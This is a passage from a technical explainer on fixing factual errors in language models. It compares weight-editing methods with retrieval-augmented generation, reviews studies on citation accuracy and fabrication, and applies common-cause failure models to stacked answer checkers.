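Side-memory methods leave the original weights unchanged. *WISE* (2024) describes one that copies a feed-forward layer and stores the edits in the copy. A router selects the copy or the original for each query. GRACE keeps its edits in an external module. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) describes a method that retrieves the relevant edit when a question comes in. These methods can protect unrelated knowledge very well, but an edit has no effect if the system fails to detect that a question needs it.

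### Testing one edit

Suppose a model still outputs that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, and an engineer edits its weights to change his club to Inter Miami. The standard tests of such an edit are efficacy (whether it works on its own prompt), paraphrase (whether it works when the prompt is reworded), locality (whether unrelated facts stay the same) and portability (whether the model can reason with the new fact). *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) divides the effects on related facts into six kinds, listed in the last six rows of the table.

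| Test | Question | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Which club does Lionel Messi play for? | Inter Miami |
| Paraphrase | Lionel Messi is a player at which club? | Inter Miami |
| Locality | Which club does Marquinhos play for? | Paris Saint-Germain, as before |
| Logical consequence | In which country does Messi live? | United States |
| Fact about the new club | Which league does Messi's club play in? | Major League Soccer |
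| Route through another person | Which club does Antonela Roccuzzo's husband play for? | Inter Miami |
| Another name | Which club does Leo Messi play for? | Inter Miami |
| Other answers to keep | Which national team does Messi play for? | Argentina |
| Other facts about the subject | Where was Messi born? | Rosario |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, on thousands of edits. They counted only edits that worked on the prompt used to make them, and asked only questions whose original answers the model knew. Average accuracy across the six kinds of question ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model.

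Edits did particularly severe damage to other facts about the same subject. After ROME edits, GPT-2 correctly answered only 38% of questions about such facts, like the one about Messi's birthplace, though it had answered all of them correctly before. ROME did better on larger models. Models more often got the logical consequences of an edit wrong when the subject was well known, probably because more facts depend on such subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-J correctly answered 54% of questions about these consequences for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones.

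Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On a LLaMA model with seven billion weights, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) found a gap of up to 24% between scores on edited facts and scores on facts that follow from them.

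### Why success fell from 96% to 38%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editing methods to correct models' wrong answers to questions from SimpleQA and two older benchmarks. Earlier tests had reported success rates of about 96%. When Yang and colleagues graded the edited models' answers as they would any chatbot's, the average success rate for Llama 2 7B was 38.5%.

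Most of the gap came from how earlier researchers tested. They used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks only whether it predicts each next token. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with the wrong name, the test supplies "Horacio" anyway before checking the surname. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer and gave partial credit for matching some of its tokens.

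Yang and colleagues changed these conditions on a sample of 3,000 questions for Llama 3 8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model generates its own answer | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
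| Judge model grades the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

ROME's score fell by about 8 percentage points when the model generated its answer freely. It fell by almost 23 when the answer ran to its natural end, because the edited model often went on to add something wrong, irrelevant or repetitive. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and then kept repeating his name. Better control over when the model stops might recover some of these answers, but users see the whole answer, and a right name followed by a false statement is still a hallucination. Adding instructions to the question stopped GRACE from applying most of its edits.

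Even a successful edit may do little more than link two names. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model answered "English" to both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Nine editing methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets.

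Small language models often handle negation badly, which might explain part of the result. However, models also answered "English" after being edited with the statement that her language is *not* English. This makes sense for ROME and similar methods, because they insert the new value at the end of the subject's name, before the model processes "is" or "is not". Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new fact was true or false, and every method scored much lower than on the usual test.

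### Collapse

A single edit can severely damage a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and counted a value above 1,000 as collapse. Each of the three models tested collapsed after certain single ROME edits, mostly those whose subject was one common word at the start of the prompt. Averaging results over thousands of edits can hide these cases.

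Repeated edits damage a model more broadly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME and MEMIT steadily damaged neighbouring facts and erased earlier edits until the model failed altogether, though MEMIT erased just over a third as many edits as ROME. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, the average success rate across methods and models fell to about 9%. ROME and MEMIT succeeded 0.2% of the time or less. FT-M, a form of ordinary fine-tuning, did best at about 40%, but it also changed most answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

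AlphaEdit withstands more edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main results at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. The table shows how often each model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Edits | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
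| 5,000 | 48.2% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 48.3% |
| 10,000 | 47.5% | 69.4% | 48.5% | 97.8% |

Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%, so the method had effectively stopped working at 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether GPT-J's later recovery was real or caused by a flaw in the test. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and the model became worse at telling which requests to refuse. Edited models produced incoherent text even when their probability scores matched the published ones. The cause could be the editing or a fault in the published code.

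Reported results are better for newer methods. *ALOE* (2026) tested its method on three models and three datasets, with up to 1,301 edits in a row. In every combination of model and dataset, at least 95.5% of its edits succeeded and at least 98.1% of unrelated answers stayed the same. On one of the datasets, ROME and MEMIT lost nearly all their edits on the two Llama models. The edits survived on Qwen3-8B, but ROME kept at most 20% of unrelated answers. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance for up to two million edits, but its developers say they did not evaluate the edited models' performance at that scale. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) still found that existing methods often tie a new fact too closely to the prompt used for the edit. Its method repeats earlier edits during later ones so that the model keeps them.

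### Reasoning models and mixtures of experts

Most editing methods assume that a model answers immediately. A reasoning model may recall the old fact, or other facts that contradict the new one, before it answers. *CRANE* (2026) found that existing methods failed in three ways on reasoning models that handle both images and text. It proposes retrieving the edited fact without changing the weights for each edit.

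The design of newer models also makes editing harder. Many leading open models, including GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.6, are mixtures of experts. They replace the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) adapts AlphaEdit to these models by computing a separate change for each expert.

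Smaller differences between models can also affect whether an edit works. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma 2 2B. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this is because Gemma rescales the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the hidden state, which distorts the edit.

These studies edited open models, mostly with 20 billion weights or fewer, in research settings, so they are not evidence that any laboratory edits facts this way in a commercial product. Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge rather than a practical method for large-scale use. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the effectiveness of editing in real applications was still unexplored.

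### An edit as a software patch

An edit, like a software patch, is a small change to a large system, and engineers can keep a record of it. GPT-J's matrix W has about 67 million numbers, but a ROME edit to it can be stored as one column and one row, 20,480 numbers in total. A version-control system could easily store thousands of these edits, each with its date, its reason and the source of the new fact. But nobody can review an edit by reading its numbers, the way a programmer reads a patch to work out much of what it will do.

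Rollback is simple if the operator has kept the previous weights. Removing one edit from the middle of a series is harder, because ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate each change from the weights that earlier edits produced. Subtracting that edit may therefore disturb the later ones. A side memory can make removal easier if it stores each edit separately.

Locality tests check that an edit hasn't damaged other facts, much as regression tests check that a software patch hasn't broken functions that worked before, but they cover very few facts. CounterFact has ten questions about similar subjects for each edit, and the version of zsRE that Meng and colleagues used has one question about an unrelated fact. Even if CounterFact's ten questions are a random sample of similar facts and the model passes all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar facts that the edit damaged is 26%.

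The effects of an edit on less closely related facts are mostly untested. Cohen and colleagues point out that changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but their benchmark doesn't check this. There are too many facts to test, and no automatic way to decide which should change. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) tested a broader range of knowledge around each edit and found clear weaknesses in methods that had scored above 90% for efficacy on the usual benchmarks. Conventional software has the same problem in principle, but programmers can divide a program into parts that interact only in specified ways, whereas a language model uses an edited W for every token it processes.

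Small side effects can outweigh the benefit of an edit. Suppose one question in 100,000 asks how many moons Saturn has. Correcting the model's wrong answer lowers the probability of failure on demand by 0.001 percentage points. If the edit also makes one in 10,000 of the other answers wrong, it adds 0.01 points, ten times the gain. To be 95% confident that the damage is smaller than the benefit, a tester would need to compare about 300,000 answers before and after the edit and find none that had become wrong.

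Testing edits before release can at least catch large failures. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights edited itself to improve at mathematics. Before the model could submit an edit, software tested the edit on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew its edit five times. The best of the three edits it submitted raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The same kind of check could work for facts if the reserved questions reflected the mix of questions the model receives in use and the model had to answer them in full.

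After editing the weights, the operator has to measure the failure rate again. With retrieval, the operator can correct the document the model answers from instead of changing the weights.

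## Correcting answers by retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents relevant to a user's question and puts parts of them in the prompt, so the model can answer from them instead of from the knowledge stored in its parameters. A corrected document can affect answers as soon as the search finds it, but each answer depends on several steps, any of which can fail.

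### The retrieval chain

The table follows the question "How many moons does Saturn have?" through a typical system. The correct total has been 285 since March 2026.

| Step | What can go wrong | How testers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The model turns the question into a query | It leaves out the date, or answers without searching | Compare the results with those of a query written by a person |
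| A search engine looks for matching documents | Its index lacks the March 2026 announcement | Share of questions for which the results include the answer |
| A ranking program puts the most useful results first | NASA's older page comes above the newer report | Position of the first useful document |
| Software puts passages from the top results in the prompt | It cuts off the sentence with the total | Share of prompts with enough evidence to answer |
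| The model writes the answer | It misreads the passage, or gives 82 from memory | Accuracy when the evidence is adequate |
| The model attaches citations | The link is dead, or the page gives a different number | Open each link and compare the page with the claim |

Some questions require several rounds of searching. In one test question, a model must add up the birth years of three boxers described only by their opponents, nationalities and Olympic Games. It has to identify each boxer before looking up the birth years, and a mistake about any of them makes the total wrong.

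### Which improvement pays most

Testers can divide the errors according to whether the prompt contained adequate evidence:

P(correct) = P(found) × P(correct if found) + P(not found) × P(correct if not found)

If a system finds adequate evidence for 90% of questions, and the model is right 95% of the time with that evidence and 30% of the time without it, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 88.5%. Questions with adequate evidence account for 4.5 percentage points of the 11.5% error rate, and questions without it account for the other 7.

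| Change | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Search misses half as often (90% found becomes 95%) | 91.75% | 8.25% | 0% |
| Half as many errors with evidence (95% right becomes 97.5%) | 90.75% | 9.25% | 0% |
| Half as many errors without evidence (30% right becomes 65%) | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Model declines whenever evidence is missing | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% |

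Halving the errors the model makes when it lacks evidence would add the most right answers, but the model would have to know far more from memory, which retrieval was meant to make unnecessary. Better search adds almost as many right answers and is usually more practical. For a nurse looking up doses, having the model decline to answer when evidence is missing is probably more valuable than either, because it prevents seven wrong answers for every three right ones it withholds.

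The gain from better search may be smaller than the table suggests. Questions whose evidence is hard to find may also be hard to answer even with that evidence. If the model got only 80% of the newly answerable questions right, the gain would be 2.5 percentage points rather than 3.25.

### Answering without enough evidence

Testers need a definition of adequate evidence to apply this split to real systems. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a prompt as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so NASA's older page is sufficient for the wrong answer of 274 moons.

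Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples correctly, so the researchers used it to label larger sets. In Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 55% of the prompts lacked sufficient context.

Models declined fewer questions when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of declined questions fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Much of this drop is the intended effect of retrieval, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. They made errors even when the documents were sufficient, so better search alone would not have fixed all the errors.

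A model that declined to answer whenever the context was insufficient would also withhold many correct answers. The leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, because they knew the missing facts, inferred them from partial evidence, or guessed correctly between two options.

An imperfect test of whether the evidence is sufficient adds to this loss. In the 88.5% example, a classifier that was right 93% of the time, both when the evidence was sufficient and when it wasn't, would make the system decline 15.6% of questions. Wrong answers would fall from 11.5% to 4.7%, but right answers would also fall, from 88.5% to 79.7%. Most of the lost right answers would be to questions for which the system had found sufficient evidence.

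Joren and colleagues therefore combined the classifier's output with the model's confidence and had the model decline to answer when the combined score was low. Among the answers that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models did give, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%. Those models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how often current models decline.

### From memory, with search and from documents

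Google's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, tests the same models with different sources of information. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

- **Parametric** has 2,104 short questions that models answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The researchers kept only questions that five open models had all got wrong.
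- **Search** has 1,884 questions, including the one about the boxers. Every model uses the same search engine.
- **Grounding** asks for long answers based only on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. One unsupported claim makes the whole answer wrong.
- **Multimodal** has about 1,500 questions about images. An answer must include the essential facts and contradict nothing known about the image.

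These are the percentages of correct answers for seven of the 15 models on the first three parts:

| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 54.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
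| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

Each part has its own questions, so subtracting one column from another does not measure the benefit of search. But scores in this table vary much less with search, from 64% to 84%, than from memory, where they run from 16% to 76%. GPT-5 mini had very little parametric knowledge and declined two-thirds of the memory questions, yet with search it scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who relies on retrieval may therefore not need the model with the most parametric knowledge.

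Accuracy also doesn't show how often models decline to answer. With search, Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4% of questions and got about 12% wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 16.9% and got about 10% wrong, so it gave fewer right answers but also slightly fewer wrong ones.

Judge models grade every part. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each memory answer three times, and Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the search answers. Both compare an answer with a key, which is fairly easy. In the grounding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 compare a long answer with a long document, and they make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tried them on 320 answers that people had labelled. Their published figures imply these counts:

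| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

Marking all 320 answers as grounded would have been correct 79% of the time, more often than either judge (76% and 72%). If the judges made mistakes at the same rates elsewhere, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%. A grounding score of 69% therefore doesn't mean that 31% of the answers contained an unsupported claim, and small differences between models mean little.

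In a later newsletter on AI benchmarks, Doroshenko reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken first place with an average of 67.7%. It scored 85.6% with search and 78.9% from memory, both higher than Gemini 3 Pro's scores in December 2025. Its average was lower than Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8%, so its scores on documents and images must have fallen by a combined total of almost nine points. In the Aggregate Digest's listing, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still first of 21 models on images, with 46.9%. These results predate the leading models of December 2026.

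### Long documents and invented details

If a search engine misses evidence, developers can put more text in the prompt. Joren and colleagues found that raising the token limit from 2,000 to 6,000 modestly increased the share of prompts with sufficient context, but raising it to 10,000 had almost no further effect.

Longer prompts can also increase errors. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on a total of 172 billion tokens. A program filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents. Because every fact in the documents came from the database, the program could score the answers without people or a judge model. Some questions were deliberately about people or details missing from the documents, so any specific answer to them was made up.

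The table gives each model's fabrication rate, which is the share of trap questions it answered with made-up information. Each rate is the lowest the model had at any temperature tested.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
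| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

The median model invented answers to about a quarter of the trap questions at the shortest length. At 200,000 tokens, every model invented answers to at least 10% of them, but Roig tested only 11 models at that length, not including GLM 4.5. The increase within a single model is better evidence of the effect of length. GLM 4.6 was among the best at 32,000 tokens and almost useless at 200,000, so a developer should test a model at the length the service will use.

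The choice of model mattered most, with overall accuracy at 32,000 tokens ranging from 25% to 97%. A model could be good at finding facts and still often invent them. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both correctly answered about 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but Llama's fabrication rate was 49.5% and GLM's was 3.4%. A test with only answerable questions would not have shown this difference.

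Temperature usually changed overall accuracy by only a few percentage points. Across 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware, a temperature of zero gave the highest accuracy in 60% and the lowest fabrication rate in 47%. The study compared zero with three higher settings, so if temperature made no difference, zero would have had the lowest fabrication rate in only about a quarter of the combinations. Roig nonetheless concludes that zero is not a safe default, because some higher setting produced less fabrication in the other 53%. A better reason to avoid zero is that models with long prompts sometimes repeat themselves without stopping. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.6% of its answers at a temperature of zero and 0.05% at a temperature of one.

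Trap questions are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in this test, so these rates don't show how often users would encounter failures. The study also left out commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

### When a document contradicts the model

Retrieval can correct an outdated fact only if the model follows the document rather than its weights. Jeripity Venkata (2026) found in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that current models usually do, even when the document is false. Each of the 450 questions came after a false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

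The models followed the false sentence less often when they had first answered from memory and then saw it as a new source that disagreed. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. The models also followed it less often when the subject was well known. Instructions had a larger effect. When prompted to use their own knowledge, the models followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

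A model should follow a retrieved document when such documents are right more often than its memory. If a model knows 70% of the facts in some field and 98% of the retrieved documents are correct, it should usually defer to them. For facts that it gets right 99.9% of the time, deferring to the same documents would make its answers worse. The best rule therefore depends on the question, and a developer has to measure both how many wrong answers retrieval corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong.

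*When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) tests how retrieved documents change the answers of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models to questions about public companies. Each model answers with no document, with a correct one, with a misleading one and with an irrelevant one. The correction rate measures how often wrong answers become right with the correct document. The misleading rate measures how often right answers become wrong with the misleading document, and the distraction rate measures the same for the irrelevant one. An overall accuracy figure would combine these effects and could hide serious harm from misleading documents.

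Irrelevant passages may do less damage than false ones. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages per question. When two of the five were irrelevant, accuracy on the questions the models answered fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. In another condition, one passage had its right answer replaced with a plausible wrong one, and the other four were irrelevant. Instructions to abstain did not reliably protect the models from the false passage. An altered passage can read like a true one, so a model needs prior knowledge or another source to detect the change.

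Outdated pages cause the same problem without anyone intending to mislead. A system that ranks pages by the publisher's reputation may rank NASA's older page on Saturn above a newer report. A model can also answer with an old fact when it has stored a newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found such cases in four open models, and adding the date to the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of them. Software can easily add the current date to every prompt, but this can't help with events after training.

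### Citations that do not support the claim

Users can check an answer more easily if it cites its sources, but a citation doesn't make the answer true. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters assessed answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and sourcing was the most common cause. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. The 20% is closest to a hallucination rate, since the 45% also includes problems such as missing context.

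The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study. Among the answers that the BBC assessed in each study, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The companies have replaced the underlying models since then, so these figures don't describe the assistants of December 2026.

Some of the links that language models cite don't work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted a link as invented if it failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of each system's links were invented, although some may have led to real pages that the archive had not saved.

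Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. The 10.7% figure covers only two agents. Google's, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied most of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may be limited to addresses it has visited, though they could not confirm this.

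Failure rates also varied by subject. In a second test, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare failed to load, compared with 4.0% on mathematics. Some of the failed links had pointed to real pages that had since disappeared, but readers still could not use them to check the answers.

Broken links in models' answers are easy to fix. When three models could test links with a small program and revise their answers, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because the sites blocked automated visitors.

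A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. In law, this could be a real judgment cited for a rule it does not contain, which is harder to notice than the invented cases that led a New York court to sanction a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested research reports by 14 models: five from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, two from Google and three open ones. Their software opened each cited page, and a judge model compared the page with the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

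| Model | Link works | Page is on the right topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures grounding. The judge marked uncertain cases as unsupported. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have been for only some of them. The true rates of support may therefore be higher. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves, since the same rules applied to every model.

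Citations became less reliable when models could search more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that models confuse sources when they combine too many. A longer report could still contain more supported claims, but its reader would have to check more citations to find them.

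A citation can pass all these checks and still point to an unreliable source. For example, an answer of 274 moons that cited NASA's older page would pass them all. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that traces a claim through its citation and supporting passage to the reliability of the source.

### Retrieval compared with editing

Retrieval and model editing have different costs and fail in different ways.

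| | Retrieval | Editing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of update | Once the search index contains the new document | Once the operator has computed and tested the edit |
| Traceability | The operator can see which passages the model received | A log can show who changed the fact, but not whether an answer used the edit |
| Cost | A search and a longer prompt for each question | Computation and tests for each edit, with little or no extra cost per question |
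| Ways of failing | The search misses the document, the document is false, or the model misreads it | The model doesn't apply the new fact to related questions, or the edit damages other facts |
| Undoing a mistake | Restore the old document | Restore the old weights |

For most facts that change, retrieval is a better choice than editing the model. In the experiment closest to a direct test, by Cohen and colleagues, placing a new fact in the prompt scored 29 percentage points higher than a ROME edit on related questions. The experiment always supplied the right fact, so it didn't account for search failures, but the gap is large enough that retrieval could fail quite a few times and still do better.

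Retrieval makes an answer easier to trace, but a list of retrieved pages isn't enough. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a research report should link each important claim to the specific evidence for it and show where sources contradict each other. An operator who finds a false answer can then tell whether to correct a document, the search, or the model's reading of the document.

Retrieval lengthens every prompt, so the total computation it adds grows with use. Five passages of 300 tokens add 1,500 tokens to a prompt, or 1.5 billion over a million questions. Editing the model's weights adds nothing to the prompt, but it can take hundreds of thousands of test answers to show that an edit does more good than harm. Editing therefore makes most sense for a few stable facts that users ask about very often, or for a model that has to work offline.

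Retrieval also leaves the old fact in the weights. If the search for Saturn's moons returns nothing useful, the model may answer 82 again.

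## Combining models, checkers and human reviewers

A service can have other models, programs or people check each answer before the user sees it. Two checks stop more false answers than one, but the gain is smaller when both miss the same ones.

### Redundancy and common causes

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of false answers. If they fail independently, 0.25% of false answers (0.05 × 0.05) get past both, so adding the second check cuts the number that get through by a factor of 20.

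Engineers rarely assume that safeguards fail completely independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand gives the example of two pressure sensors on the same pipe connection. If solids block the connection, neither sensor detects high pressure. Two language models that read the same outdated page about Saturn's moons have the same problem.

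The most common way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. Q is the probability that one check misses a false answer, and β is the fraction of those misses that come from a cause shared by all the checks. For two checks:

probability that both miss = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate misses on the same answer. With Q = 5% and β = 10%, the result is 0.5% + 0.2% = 0.7%, almost three times the figure for independent checks.

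| β | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

However many checks there are, the result can't fall below βQ. At β = 50%, a third check is almost worthless.

IEC 61508 estimates β with a checklist of about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation and differences in design. The resulting values range from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of a safety system, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Rausand points out that the beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component at once. In practice, three language models out of five might share a mistake.

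### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Swedish State Railways used two such programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

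Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

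Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed. One version from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of the same tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification for these faults.

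Redundancy still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that the average version failed 702 of the million tests, while the average pair failed together on 13. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on 0.4. Adding a second version therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 50, compared with about 1,900 under independence. In the beta-factor model, β was about 2%. A majority vote of all 27 versions would have been right every time, since no more than eight failed on any test.

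The experiment covered one small program, so β could be higher or lower elsewhere. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

### Errors that language models share

Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, because writing N versions of a program cost about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with it again. Asking several models the same factual question is even cheaper, but their errors overlap much more than they would by chance.

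Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because people and models alike are more likely to pick some wrong options than others.

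These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of β. If a second model is wrong on half of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the first model's errors.

After allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. Switching to another company's model therefore reduces shared errors less than one might expect, particularly if both models are accurate.

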